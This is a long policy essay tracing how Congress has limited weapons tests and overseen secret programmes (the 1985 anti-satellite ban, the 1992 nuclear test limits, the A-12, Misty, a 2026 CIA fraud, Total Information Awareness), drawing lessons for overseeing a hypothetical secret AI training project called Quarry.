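In 1983 the Federation of American Scientists called homing sensors the most critical and least developed part of anti-satellite technology, and argued that a halt to tests against objects in space would limit their development. Congress could therefore delay the weapon just by stopping tests against real targets, without closing any laboratories.

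In August 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, announced a moratorium on anti-satellite launches as long as other countries kept such weapons out of space. His government also proposed a treaty to ban testing and destroy existing systems. The Office of Technology Assessment (1985), which advised Congress on technology, found in *ASAT Arms Control* that American experts disagreed about the motive. Some saw the offers as propaganda, while others thought Soviet leaders really wanted limits, either because American engineers would probably outdo Soviet ones or because limits might obstruct President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. A long freeze would also have preserved a Soviet lead, since the Soviet Union already had a working weapon and the United States did not.

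Reagan showed no interest in negotiating, so Congress began to put conditions on anti-satellite funding. In 1983 it withheld $19.4 million for early purchases until Reagan had reported on his arms control policy. He reported in March 1984 that no further agreement had yet been found that would serve American interests overall, partly because cheating would be hard to detect. Later that year Congress forbade any test against an object in space before March 1985 and allowed no more than three in the fiscal year. Before each test, Reagan had to certify, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits.

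George Brown, a California Democrat, wanted a simpler rule, under which the United States would not test unless the Soviet Union did. The House adopted his amendment in 1984, but the Senate would not accept it. The House passed it again in June 1985, by 229 to 193, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The Senate had just rejected, by 51 to 35, a ban proposed by John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat. John Warner, a Virginia Republican, called it "a unilateral concession" that would weaken American negotiators in Geneva (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon*).

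### What Congress could check

Brown had good information to support his argument. On 4 June 1985 he asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, about the programme's cost, schedule and tests. GAO answered ten days later in *Status Of The U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1985). The estimated cost had reached $4.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion in GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program Needs a Fresh Look* (1983). The Air Force planned twelve flight tests and had carried out two, neither against a target. A technical review group had listed 30 concerns to resolve before the third, and put the chance of that test meeting all its main objectives below 50 per cent.

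Congress was told about the anti-satellite programme and could check what it heard. Auditors who had spoken to the Air Force and read its documents told Brown the odds that the weapon would work, and he could quote the figures in public. Albert Engel, the congressman who tried to inspect Oak Ridge in 1944, learned only what the roads and houses cost.

Reagan certified on 20 August 1985 that a test was necessary. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets 'Feel Free' to Lift Their Moratorium on Space Weapons* (1985) reported Moscow's announcement that it would "consider itself free" to drop its moratorium if the test went ahead. The special target still had problems, so the Air Force chose an old scientific satellite instead. The missile hit it more than 300 miles up on 13 September, as the Los Angeles Times' *ASAT Destroys Target in Space* (1985) reported the next day. The collision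 left more than 250 pieces of debris large enough to track, the last of which fell out of orbit in 2002.

### A ban with a condition

The programme ended despite the successful test. In December, House members got Brown's rule into a catch-all spending law, which Reagan could not veto without holding up the Pentagon's money. Section 8097 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-190* (1985) barred spending money from that law "or any other Act" to test the weapon against an object in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted such a test, with a dedicated anti-satellite weapon, after 3 October 1985.

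Congress drafted the ban carefully. It also covered money from every other law, so the Air Force could not pay for a test from another account, as the Army had done for the atomic bomb. Because of the starting date, Soviet tests before the moratorium did not count. Reagan himself had to certify that the Soviets had tested, but he could not easily stretch the facts, since both sides tracked each other's launches. He wanted to test, but there was no later Soviet test he could cite.

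The wording also let the Air Force keep firing the missile at targets that did not legally count as objects in space, though it could no longer shoot at the two target satellites it had put into orbit the day before Congress acted. Peace Magazine described a Pentagon plan in 1986 to have the weapon home in on the heat of a star. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*, the aim of two or three more tests that year was to keep up "at least some momentum". The Air Force continued testing within the limits.

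Stars were a poor substitute for test targets. In GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1986), an Air Force official conceded that the programme's money would not be well spent without tests against targets, and the auditors agreed that such tests were critical. The contracts were then costing about $10 million a month. The auditors also warned that restarting the programme after a shutdown would be very expensive, so a cancellation was likely to last.

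Congress renewed the ban in 1986. In May 1987 Reagan appealed for its repeal in the White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), arguing that the Soviet Union did not need to keep testing because it already had a proven weapon. The House voted that year to keep the ban, and in November the White House and Congress agreed to extend it, again with an exception if the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Air Force ended the programme in March 1988. A month later Congress declined to renew the ban, but also refused $100 million for a ground-based replacement.

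### Who or what stopped the missile?

The programme had technical trouble and rising costs, but neither seems to have been enough to end it. GAO had doubted as early as 1983 whether the Air Force was building the right system. However, the third test succeeded despite the poor odds. A Pentagon study in late 1986 found that the missile was the only practical near-term answer to Soviet satellites, and the department planned three tests against targets for 1988. An Air Force history, *Antisatellite Systems*, describes the weapon as having a high degree of technical success and attributes its end to "budgetary constraints and Congressional restrictions".

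The Air Force had some reason to blame Congress for the failure, but the two causes given in the Air Force's history were connected. Air Force officials told GAO that the 1983 hold on funding had delayed contracts by about five months and pushed back the date the missile would be ready. Delay tends to raise costs, and a costly weapon with no prospect of a proper test is hard to defend when budgets are set. On balance, Congress stopped a troubled programme that the administration still wanted, and it might not have managed to stop a cheap, reliable one.

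It is harder to credit Congress with Soviet restraint. The last Soviet test was in June 1982, more than three years before the ban. Soviet leaders did not carry out their threat after the American test in September 1985, even though Congress had not yet passed the ban. Economic weakness probably made them less keen on another contest in space, but it cannot fully explain their restraint, because work on other Soviet space weapons continued. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched what was reportedly a test platform for a space "battle station", but it failed to reach orbit. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had learned of the project only shortly before the launch, refused to fund it further.

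The ban did give Soviet leaders a reason to keep their moratorium, because if they tested, Reagan would be free to test too. In 1987 the White House complained that the Soviet Union would hold back as long as doing so served its purposes "by tying our hands", which is roughly how Brown's condition was supposed to work.

The restraint outlasted the law. The Secure World Foundation suggests that a norm against destroying satellites in tests lasted more than two decades after the mid-1980s. China, which had not been part of the arrangement, broke it in 2007.

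### The nuclear test limits of 1992

By 1992 the United States had been testing nuclear weapons for 47 years. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in October 1991, and Russia continued the suspension after the Soviet Union broke up two months later. In the summer of 1992 the House added a one-year ban to the bill that funded nuclear testing, with an exception if the former Soviet Union tested.

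The Senate's version came from Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska and George Mitchell of Maine, the majority leader. As Hatfield introduced it on 3 August, in the text printed in the Congressional Record, the amendment had four main parts:

- No American test could take place before 1 July 1993.
- After that, the president could test only under an annual report to the defence committees, and only if 90 days passed without Congress adopting a joint resolution against it. (The president could veto such a resolution, so this was weaker than the legislative veto of the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.)
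- The report could propose at most five tests in each period and fifteen in all over four fiscal years. Their purpose had to be the safety of warheads, apart from one reliability test a period if the president certified that it was vital and Congress did not object. Britain could use one of the permitted tests in each period.
- All American underground tests would end after 30 September 1996.

The report also had to include a schedule for resuming talks with Russia and a plan for a worldwide ban by the same date in 1996. Members of Congress cannot negotiate a treaty themselves, but they could set a deadline for the negotiators.

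The main objection was about safety. J. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat, told the Senate that most American warheads lacked modern protection, such as explosives that are almost impossible to set off by accident, and that only nuclear tests could prove new designs. He put a list of 32 accidents with nuclear weapons into the record. None had produced a nuclear explosion, though two had scattered radioactive material widely. He said the government planned four or five tests that year, all but one for safety.

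Hatfield's amendment addressed this by allowing the laboratories up to fifteen tests to make warheads safer, provided that they first installed the safety features and then stopped testing. In the debate over Quarry, officials could similarly argue that they must train a more powerful model to learn how to control it. A capped allowance of training runs for safety work would at least oblige them to explain the purpose of each run.

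President George H. W. Bush signed the bill into law on 2 October 1992. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on underground nuclear weapons tests* preserves the final text, which kept the 1996 cut-off but added that the ban would end if a foreign state tested after that date.

### From a moratorium to a treaty

The United States conducted its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992 and never carried out the fifteen tests the law permitted. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva the following January. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the cut-off in the American law.

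The deadline gave Clinton's officials a strong reason to finish the treaty, because the United States would have to stop testing in any case and a treaty would bind other countries too. It arguably also weakened their bargaining position, since they had little left to trade. American restraint did not immediately stop tests elsewhere. China kept testing until July 1996, and France, which had suspended its tests in 1992, resumed them for several months in 1995 and 1996, but both then signed the treaty.

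Hatfield and Exon also had to defend the ban against very small nuclear tests. In 1995, according to the Congressional Record, they moved to strike a programme of these "hydronuclear experiments" from a defence bill. As with the anti-satellite missile test against a star, people who wanted to continue testing looked for an activity just outside what the law banned.

The end of the Cold War explains much more of this case than of the earlier one. In 1985 Congress overrode a popular president while the rivalry with Moscow was tense. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had already stopped testing, so the risk was smaller. That did not make a ban inevitable, since the US government was still planning tests. Congress set the date, the cap and the link to a treaty. In both cases Congress was responding to a halt that Moscow had already begun, so neither case shows what Congress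 would do while a rival was still going ahead.

In 1999 the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty that Congress had helped to bring about, and it has never entered into force. The domestic prohibition remains in the U.S. Code, under *Testing of nuclear weapons*, but on a plain reading the first of India's tests in May 1998 lifted it. Pakistan also tested that month, and North Korea tested six times from 2006 to 2017. Since India's test, presidents have been able to decide whether to test, although they would still need money from Congress.

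This resulted from how Congress wrote the exception. The anti-satellite ban would end only if the president certified that one particular rival had acted. The nuclear ban would end after a test by any foreign state, even one with a far smaller arsenal than America's.

### Nuclear testing in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people thought he meant explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that he had addressed the order to the Department of War (the Pentagon), though the Department of Energy runs nuclear tests. Experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and gain a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

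In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that the administration had made no decision about a nuclear testing programme, as Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reported. He did not rule out underground explosions. In May Chris Wright, the energy secretary, testified that there was still no technical need for explosive tests, but that the president might have "other reasons", according to the Russian state news agency TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) added that his agency runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. These substitutes help to explain why the moratorium has lasted so long.

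DiNanno also accused Russia and China of conducting secret underground tests, which he said put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage. Both governments deny the charge, and some experts dispute it. Secret tests can be hard to detect because a small explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a much weaker shock wave than an ordinary test. NNSA (2026) announced that American scientists set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve their ability to detect low-yield tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the kind of testing China is alleged to conduct.

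A condition tied to a rival's conduct works well when everyone can see whether the rival has acted. In 1987 nobody seriously claimed that the Soviet Union had secretly destroyed a satellite. In 2026 officials can cite tests that outsiders cannot confirm, so a legislator who wants to keep the moratorium cannot easily prove them wrong.

### Could Congress do the same to an AI training run?

The nearest equivalent to a weapons test would be a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. It uses large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the work they do. A modern version of Brown's amendment might bar federal funding for any run above a certain amount of compute until the president certified that a named rival had completed one after a given date.

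| What helped Congress | Weapons tests | A large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Few events | Twelve planned missile flights; four or five nuclear tests planned for 1992 | Partly. The largest runs are few, but many smaller experiments lead up to them |
| High cost | A $4.1 billion missile programme | Yes, but the chips can do other work |
| Visible from outside | Tracked launches, debris, shock waves | Mostly no. A data centre is visible, but its calculations are not |
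| Publicly known | Open debates and published audits | Not if the project is secret |
| Government money | Yes | Only in a state-funded project |
| Hard to do without | An untested missile was of doubtful use | Yes for a wholly new model, less so for improving an old one |
| Clear definition | Mostly, with disputes at the edges | No natural line between a permitted run and a forbidden one |

A limit on training could be more powerful than a limit on testing in one respect, because an AI model doesn't exist until a laboratory trains it. A nuclear laboratory that cannot test still has the weapon it has designed, and may have good reason to think it works.

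But the limit would be easier to get around. Quarry's managers could stay below the threshold and then train the same model further, or combine several smaller ones. They could also find methods that need less compute, so a threshold set in 2027 would allow much more capable models by 2029. And while the Air Force's star was a poor substitute for a satellite, a training run just under the limit might be almost as good as one just over it.

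A pause in training is also easy to reverse. Engineers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so they can resume training later and use the chips for something else in the meantime. GAO expected restarting the missile programme to be very expensive, which made the American halt more believable. A rival would have less reason to believe in a halt at Quarry, because its managers could resume training in an afternoon.

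The hardest part of the bargain is verifying the rival's side. The American president would have to certify that a foreign training run had taken place, possibly in a building that looked like any other data centre. Analysts have suggested ways to detect training, but none yet gives a signal as clear as a destroyed satellite. A secret run could stay hidden for a long time, as Soviet work on biological weapons did. Even a president who wanted to keep the pause would struggle to show that the rival had not cheated, and one who wanted to go ahead could cite intelligence that few members of Congress were allowed to see.

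Congress would have the best chance of stopping an acknowledged programme that used federal money for a few enormous runs at known sites, if the rival state had already announced a pause. Quarry is close to the opposite. If it were a waived special access programme, Congress could not name it in a public law and would have to put the ban in the classified annex. The ban could still cut off Quarry's money, but officials in the rival state would never read it and so would have no reason to hold back in return.

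## Secret aircraft, satellites and an invented programme

Members of Congress could argue about the anti-satellite missile in public, using auditors' figures. They have much less information when a programme is covered by special access rules, and oversight of such programmes went wrong in different ways in three American cases. In 1990 Congress heard a false account of a stealth aircraft because the bad news had not left the programme. In 2004 some senators knew about a secret satellite and wanted to end it, but could not. In 2025 and 2026 a CIA official took about $194 million from the government, most of it through a special access programme that did not exist.

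### The A-12: bad news that stayed inside

In the 1980s the Navy wanted a stealthy bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers and replace the ageing A-6 Intruder. In January 1988 it hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop one, the A-12, as a special access programme. The contract had a target price of about $4.4 billion and a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the companies had to pay anything above the ceiling. The Navy meant the ceiling to protect taxpayers, but it also gave everyone involved a reason not to admit that the work could not be done for that price, since the companies would then face a huge loss unless the Navy rescued them.

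The numbers were available. On large defence contracts, companies regularly report what the work completed so far was expected to cost and what it actually cost, and analysts use the difference to forecast the final cost. Suppose a job has a budget of $4 billion, and the part finished so far should have cost $1 billion but cost $1.25 billion. If the rest overruns at the same rate, the whole job will cost $5 billion. A manager can reply that the early problems are over and efficiency will improve, but each report that shows no improvement weakens that argument.

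By early 1990, cost data indicated that the A-12 would far exceed its cost ceiling. The programme's cost analyst prepared a range of forecasts, and the Navy's programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, favoured the more optimistic ones. Another analyst, in the office of the Pentagon's acquisition chief, expected an overrun of about $1 billion and a delay of about a year. Neither analyst's warning reached Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, who was then reviewing the Pentagon's main aircraft programmes.

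Cheney presented his review to Congress on 26 April 1990. He cut the planned purchase of A-12s from 858 to 620 but supported the programme and gave no sign that it was in serious trouble. On 1 June, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that the aircraft would miss some of its performance requirements, and that they could not absorb the cost overrun.

The Navy secretary, Lawrence Garrett, asked a senior Navy lawyer, Chester Paul Beach, to find out how this had happened. Beach finished his report, the *A-12 Administrative Inquiry*, in November 1990. He mostly described errors of judgement, and concluded that the data available to the managers did not justify their optimism. He also warned that the pressure on managers to defend their programmes was an "abiding cultural problem" that would cause similar failures elsewhere. Garrett removed Elberfeld and disciplined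 two admirals.

Cheney cancelled the aircraft on 7 January 1991, complaining that "no one could tell me how much the program was going to cost". By then the government had paid the companies about $2.7 billion for the aircraft and had received none.

Secrecy was only part of the problem, since open programmes also overrun and their managers are also optimistic. But it reduced the number of people who might have contradicted Elberfeld. Few outsiders could see the figures, and trade reporters and independent engineers, who often spot trouble in an ordinary aircraft programme, knew little about this one. The defence committees knew that the A-12 existed and what the Navy wanted to spend on it, but they could not easily tell that the account they heard in April was already wrong, because it came through the same chain of officials that had filtered out the warnings.

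The companies later argued in court that secrecy had also harmed the engineering, because the government had learned how to build stealth aircraft from two earlier secret programmes, the F-117 and the B-2, and had failed to share that knowledge. The courts never settled whether this was true, because a proper hearing would have exposed military secrets. Even after the programme was cancelled, nobody outside the compartments could establish why it had failed. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could recover money from the other, since judges could not safely examine the dispute. The litigation ended in 2014 with a settlement worth about $400 million to the Navy.

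Congress played little part in ending the A-12. Cheney cancelled it himself when officials could not give him a reliable figure for the final cost, and House members held their hearings on the failure after Beach had reported. Nothing suggests that the Soviet Union, then in its last year, changed its plans because of the cancellation.

The equivalent of Elberfeld's cost data in Quarry, the imaginary AI programme, might be a poor result on a safety test. The manager could decide that the test was too pessimistic, or that the next version of the model would pass. Legislators would then hear a sincere and confident briefing from a secretary of defence who had never seen the result.

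### Misty: a committee that knew and lost

The second case is a series of photographic satellites that journalists and historians call Misty, a name the government has never publicly confirmed. A country that knows when a spy satellite will pass overhead can hide things or stop work until it has gone, so designers tried to make Misty very hard to see from the ground. The space shuttle Atlantis reportedly launched the first satellite in 1990, and a rocket reportedly launched the second from California in 1999. Amateur observers in Europe found the first within the year.

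By 2004 the government was planning another stealth satellite. The Washington Post's Dana Priest reported that December that its expected cost had grown from about $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and that it could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. Critics told her that other satellites and aircraft could do much of the job. They also doubted that stealth was worth so much now that the most important targets were different from those of the Cold War.

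Several members of the Senate intelligence committee agreed with the critics. Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the committee's senior Democrat, told the Senate in December 2004 that he objected to a major programme he considered wasteful and "dangerous to the national security". He could not name it or say what it did. According to Rockefeller, the Senate had voted two years in a row to end the programme, and negotiators from the two chambers had restored it each time. He and three other Democrats, including Ron Wyden of Oregon, refused to sign the final intelligence bill. Rockefeller threatened to ask for a closed session of the whole Senate if the programme was requested again the next year.

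The senators who objected had been told about the programme and had studied it closely enough to judge its cost and value. They were far better informed than the committees that heard Cheney in April 1990. They lost because the Senate committee shared control of the money with other committees. The House intelligence committee supported the satellite, and so, reportedly, did the appropriators in both chambers.

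Agencies may spend money on intelligence only if Congress has specifically authorised it, which should give the intelligence committees a veto. But Congress usually adds a sentence to the annual defence spending law that treats the law's intelligence money as authorised until an intelligence authorisation act passes. This keeps the agencies running when the act is late, but it also lets appropriators fund the agencies without the intelligence committees. Appropriators had to do so after the bill of December 2004, because Congress did not enact another intelligence authorisation until October 2010.

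In June 2007 the Associated Press reported that Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had ended the satellite programme. McConnell gave no public explanation. Rockefeller had become chairman of the Senate intelligence committee that January, and his long opposition may have made the satellite harder to defend, but its cost would have worried a new director anyway. Because the records are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much Congress contributed to the decision.

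Publicity might have helped Rockefeller. Any senator could ask to read the classified annex, but those who did not had only Rockefeller's word that something in it was a mistake. He could not publish an auditor's estimate, as George Brown did with the anti-satellite missile, or ask voters whether they wanted to spend $9.5 billion this way. Quarry's opponents on a committee would have the same problem. If the intelligence committees turned against the project but the appropriators still supported it, the opponents would have to persuade colleagues who knew almost nothing about it, without telling them what it was.

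### David Rush and the programme that did not exist

David Rush, who worked in the CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology, pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud on 6 October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison and is due to be sentenced on 28 January 2027.

Court filings describe two made-up government projects. The first was a special access programme that supposedly needed luxury property in Florida. Rush had someone else move about $145 million to a holding company, which spent much of it on four properties in Palm Beach and Hobe Sound. Prosecutors say Rush meant to resell them at a profit. The second was a "sensitive government activity" that supposedly needed gold.

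*Phanh phui vụ bán hồ sơ mật của cựu nhân viên CIA*, a Vietnamese article in Báo Mới based on the court documents, gives the most detailed account of the gold. A government contractor paid a subcontractor, which bought 298 bars for about $46.4 million, recorded the serial numbers and delivered the bars to Rush's office in Virginia. In March 2026 Rush told the people involved that the gold had gone to its intended recipients. In May the FBI searched his home and found all 298 bars, with matching serial numbers. He had also spent about $1.8 million of public money on private flights, including one round trip for a single member of his family.

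The fraud worked because Rush used the ordinary security procedures of a real programme. According to Báo Mới, he "read in" colleagues and contractors, meaning he formally admitted them to the invented programme, and had some of them sign non-disclosure agreements. He said that senior officials had approved the programme and that only a small group could know about it. When a contracting officer questioned some of the transactions, Rush replied that the officer had no "need to know". He could also propose spending, define its purpose and approve some of the payments, so he sometimes approved his own requests.

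Anyone who had doubts could ask Rush for proof but would get only more assurances, and asking somebody outside the circle would break the rules they had just signed. A genuine secret programme can sound much the same. In 1945 Congressman Albert Engel had to accept the Manhattan Project partly because a War Department official told him that important people and companies were behind it, which was true.

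Rush's real work probably made his story easier to believe. ThePrint's *CIA officer held in gold bars scandal worked with top Pentagon official* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes his part in a classified programme to spy on China. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, reportedly wanted Rush to have a significant role in it, and did not know about the criminal investigation when he asked the CIA to let Rush work with him.

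Some of the best-known claims about the case come from anonymous sources and date from June 2026, before the plea. Their main source was the Washington Post's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold allegedly created fake ‘black box’ spy* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official accused of stealing $40 million in gold with fake top-secret* (2026) repeats the Post's account that Rush presented his programme as a plan to keep the government running after a catastrophe and read two colleagues into it, who may not have known it was false. Some early reports linked the gold to this programme, but the later filing treats the gold as a separate scheme.

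| Claim | Where it stood after the guilty plea |
|---|---|
| Rush invented a special access programme to buy property | Set out in the court filing that accompanied the plea |
| He invented a separate activity to obtain gold | Set out in the same filing |
| He gave a foreign official information about the identity of a secret US source | A filing says he admitted this to investigators, but his plea is to wire fraud |
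| He presented the programme as emergency planning for the government | Reported from anonymous sources |
| Two colleagues knowingly helped him | Not established |
| A superior approved the programme, or should have noticed it | Not publicly explained |

Rush's lawyer, Jessica Carmichael, argued in June that he had obtained the gold properly and had never claimed it was his. She declined to comment after the plea. The investigation continues, and the director of national intelligence has asked the intelligence agencies' inspector general to look into the case, according to El Cronista's *Ex-CIA official pleads guilty after $46 million in gold bars were found*.

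Congress seems to have learned of the fraud no earlier than the public did. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, asked in a statement, "From an oversight standpoint, how the hell did this happen?" (quoted in Lyn, 2026, *CIA officer accused of stealing $40M in gold bars by creating fake*). It happened partly because the rules on notifying Congress depend on officials who know that a programme exists. If Rush's superiors had never heard of his programme, they could not report it. The money was also easy to lose among larger sums, since the whole loss comes to about a quarter of one per cent of the 2027 request for the National Intelligence Program.

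The CIA's own investigators found the fraud and referred it to the FBI. They might have found it sooner if someone other than Rush had kept an official list of programme names, and the contracting officer could have checked the name against it without learning what the programme did. If congressional committee staff had the same list, they could compare it with the accounts and ask about any payment that didn't belong to a listed programme.

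The list would be harder to use against real programmes that officials want to hide, because the managers of a hidden Quarry would have help from their superiors, whom Rush had to fool. His case still shows that one official, with some unwitting helpers, could move tens of millions of dollars at a time inside an agency with auditors, lawyers and contracting staff. A data centre would cost far more and involve many more people, but its managers could also get genuine signatures.

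### How Congress responded

Before Rush pleaded guilty, the House intelligence committee approved a bill that addressed the case. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that the bill would forbid intelligence agencies to hide financial information from the intelligence committees. It would also give the agencies' inspector general more law enforcement powers and put pressure on agencies that cannot pass a financial audit.

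The ban on concealment might have done little to stop Rush, who was already breaking the law and hiding the truth from his own agency. It would matter more in a dispute with officials who knew the facts and preferred not to share them, because the committees could cite a specific prohibition instead of arguing about how much protection "due regard" for secrets allows. The audit provisions fit the Rush case better, because an auditor who follows payments does not have to rely on a manager's description of what they were for.

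The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence included related measures in its own bill in August. One would require an agency's top lawyer to tell the committees whenever the agency refers a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, as the CIA did with Rush. Another would give inspectors general seven days to provide security advice to whistleblowers who plan to contact the committees. A contracting officer with doubts about a programme could then quickly find out how to raise them without breaking secrecy rules.

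The committee also complained that "siloes" impede its oversight of space programmes. Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 contains much of the law on intelligence. A military special access programme and an intelligence one can therefore work on the same problem but report to different committees, and each can deny access to the other's overseers. The committee's members need to know how the military would protect intelligence satellites from attack, but some of that information is held in compartmented military programmes.

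One remedy so far has been the one-time read-in, which lets someone hear about a programme once without getting regular access to it. The committee thanked the defence committees for endorsing such read-ins for certain military programmes. It also directed the head of the Space Force and the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs spy satellites, to brief it together each year, with all compartmented information on space available.

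This is better than nothing, but a single hearing does not show how a programme changes over time. The warning signs in the A-12 programme came from a series of cost figures over many months. A senator who hears once that Quarry will finish in 2028 cannot tell, a year later, that the date has moved or that a promised safety test has disappeared from the plan. An annual briefing helps, although the people who run the programmes would still give it.

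The opponents who defeated Rockefeller in Congress knew about the satellite and disagreed with him. The split between military and intelligence overseers can create a different problem. Each committee may see half of a programme and assume that another is watching the rest. If the Pentagon trained Quarry's model and an intelligence agency used it, the defence committees might know how much computing power it had, and the intelligence committees might know what it could do. Neither group would have enough information to judge how close the project was to superintelligence.

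### The case for keeping the circle small

Officials have serious reasons for limiting access. In October 2024, two top secret documents about Israel's preparations to strike Iran appeared on Telegram. The leak delayed the attack, according to Rizzo's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty in leak of secret files on Israel*. The source was Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who downloaded the documents at the American embassy in Cambodia. Prosecutors said he had also kept many reports on the Middle East after losing his authority to see them. Tighter compartments might have prevented some of this. A leak from an AI project could do more lasting harm, because a rival could keep using a stolen model.

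Some officials believe that Congress itself is a source of leaks. Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* excerpts an article describing two occasions when the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, briefly stopped sending reports to legislators and their staff. These followed the American attack on Iran in June 2025 and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in January 2026. Her team had accused legislators of leaking.

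Misty gives this view some support. Rockefeller kept the details to himself, but his protest prompted reporters to look for the programme, and within days they had published its price and some of its limitations. However, hobbyists had tracked the first satellite fourteen years earlier, and the historian Jeffrey Richelson had published the programme's name in 2001. The protest revealed something about American plans to foreign governments, but not the existence of stealth satellites.

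The other two cases are less helpful to defenders of secrecy. Rahman and Rush were both cleared insiders, and neither worked for Congress. KJZZ's *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026) reports that Rush had access to some of the most closely held information in the government and admitted giving a foreign official information about a secret source. Keeping a secret among fewer people reduces the number who might betray it, but also the number who might notice a betrayal.

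Secrecy is also a weaker reason to exclude legislators from a large programme. Thousands of people at two companies worked on the A-12. If a secret AI project employed 2,000 people, giving access to 20 more legislators and staff would increase the number of people who know about it by 1 per cent. The risk of exposure could rise by more than that, since politicians are attractive targets for foreign spies and sometimes gain from a leak. Even so, the added legislators are unlikely to be the main security problem in a project of that size. The argument for exclusion is stronger for something like the identity of a foreign agent, which only a handful of people may know.

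It also depends on what Congress needs to see. Kyzer, who writes for a recruitment site for people with security clearances, argues that need-to-know should not become a blanket excuse to avoid scrutiny. Officials could admit that the A-12 was over budget without revealing the shape of its wing, and the contracting officer who questioned Rush did not need to know what a real programme would have done in Florida. Much useful oversight concerns prices, dates and signatures, which managers could share more widely than designs.

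An AI project makes this separation harder. A legislator can check a budget without seeing the model, but would probably also want test results and a forecast of when the next model will be ready. A rival in a race would want the same facts, and might speed up if a leak showed that Quarry was ahead. A committee would therefore have to protect the schedule and the test results almost as carefully as the model itself, and get them from someone other than Quarry's manager.

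## Secret surveillance software: Total Information Awareness and Stellar Wind

Two American surveillance programmes that began after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are the closest precedents for a secret AI project, because both relied on software. Software is easier to continue after losing its budget than a satellite or a bomber, since engineers can copy it, rename it and keep working under another agency's contract. Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research programme that Congress ended in 2003, although much of the work continued elsewhere. Stellar Wind was the code name for surveillance that President George W. Bush ordered without court warrants. A few members of Congress knew about it, and Congress later made much of it lawful.

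### Poindexter's early-warning system

In October 2001 John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, proposed a surveillance system to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more ambitious research. He called his presentation "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). The September 11 hijackers had bought plane tickets by credit card, made phone calls and taken flying lessons, and Poindexter thought software could pick out such traces from the many innocent ones. His system would search government databases and private records, including emails, card purchases and car rentals, to warn of attacks before they happened.

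DARPA hired Poindexter to run the programme. In the 2003 fiscal year the agency set aside $137.5 million for research on the separate tools and $10 million to join them into a prototype, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. One group of tools looked for people with acquaintances in common. Interrogators at Guantánamo Bay used these tools on stacks of interview reports and found connections they had missed. Poindexter also funded research on protecting the privacy of people who were not terrorists. Intelligence agencies tested the tools on a classified network, often with real data. By August 2003 the network had 320 users, including staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

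Poindexter had first planned to classify the whole programme, but DARPA ran it openly, which helped to attract ideas. It also meant that critics could read about it. In late 2002 the New York Times columnist William Safire attacked the plan as Orwellian and reminded readers of Poindexter's part in the Iran-Contra affair, a secret sale of missiles to Iran in the 1980s. (An appeals court had overturned his convictions.)

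### A ban with an exception

Congress first restricted Total Information Awareness and then stopped funding it. In early 2003 it adopted an amendment by Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who later opposed the Misty satellite. The amendment required a detailed report by 20 May, or the programme would lose its funding. According to the text reproduced by EPIC, a privacy group, Congress also stated that nobody should use the programme to develop technology for spying on Americans without consulting Congress.

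That summer the public learned that Poindexter's office was also studying a market in which analysts could bet on terrorist attacks. He resigned in August. In September Congress eliminated the programme's funding (Government Executive, *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003).

Congress drafted the ban broadly (*Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003). Like the anti-satellite ban of 1985, it applied to money in "this or any other Act". It also covered the individual components that DARPA had developed and any successor programme in any federal agency, so a change of name would not have been enough to escape it.

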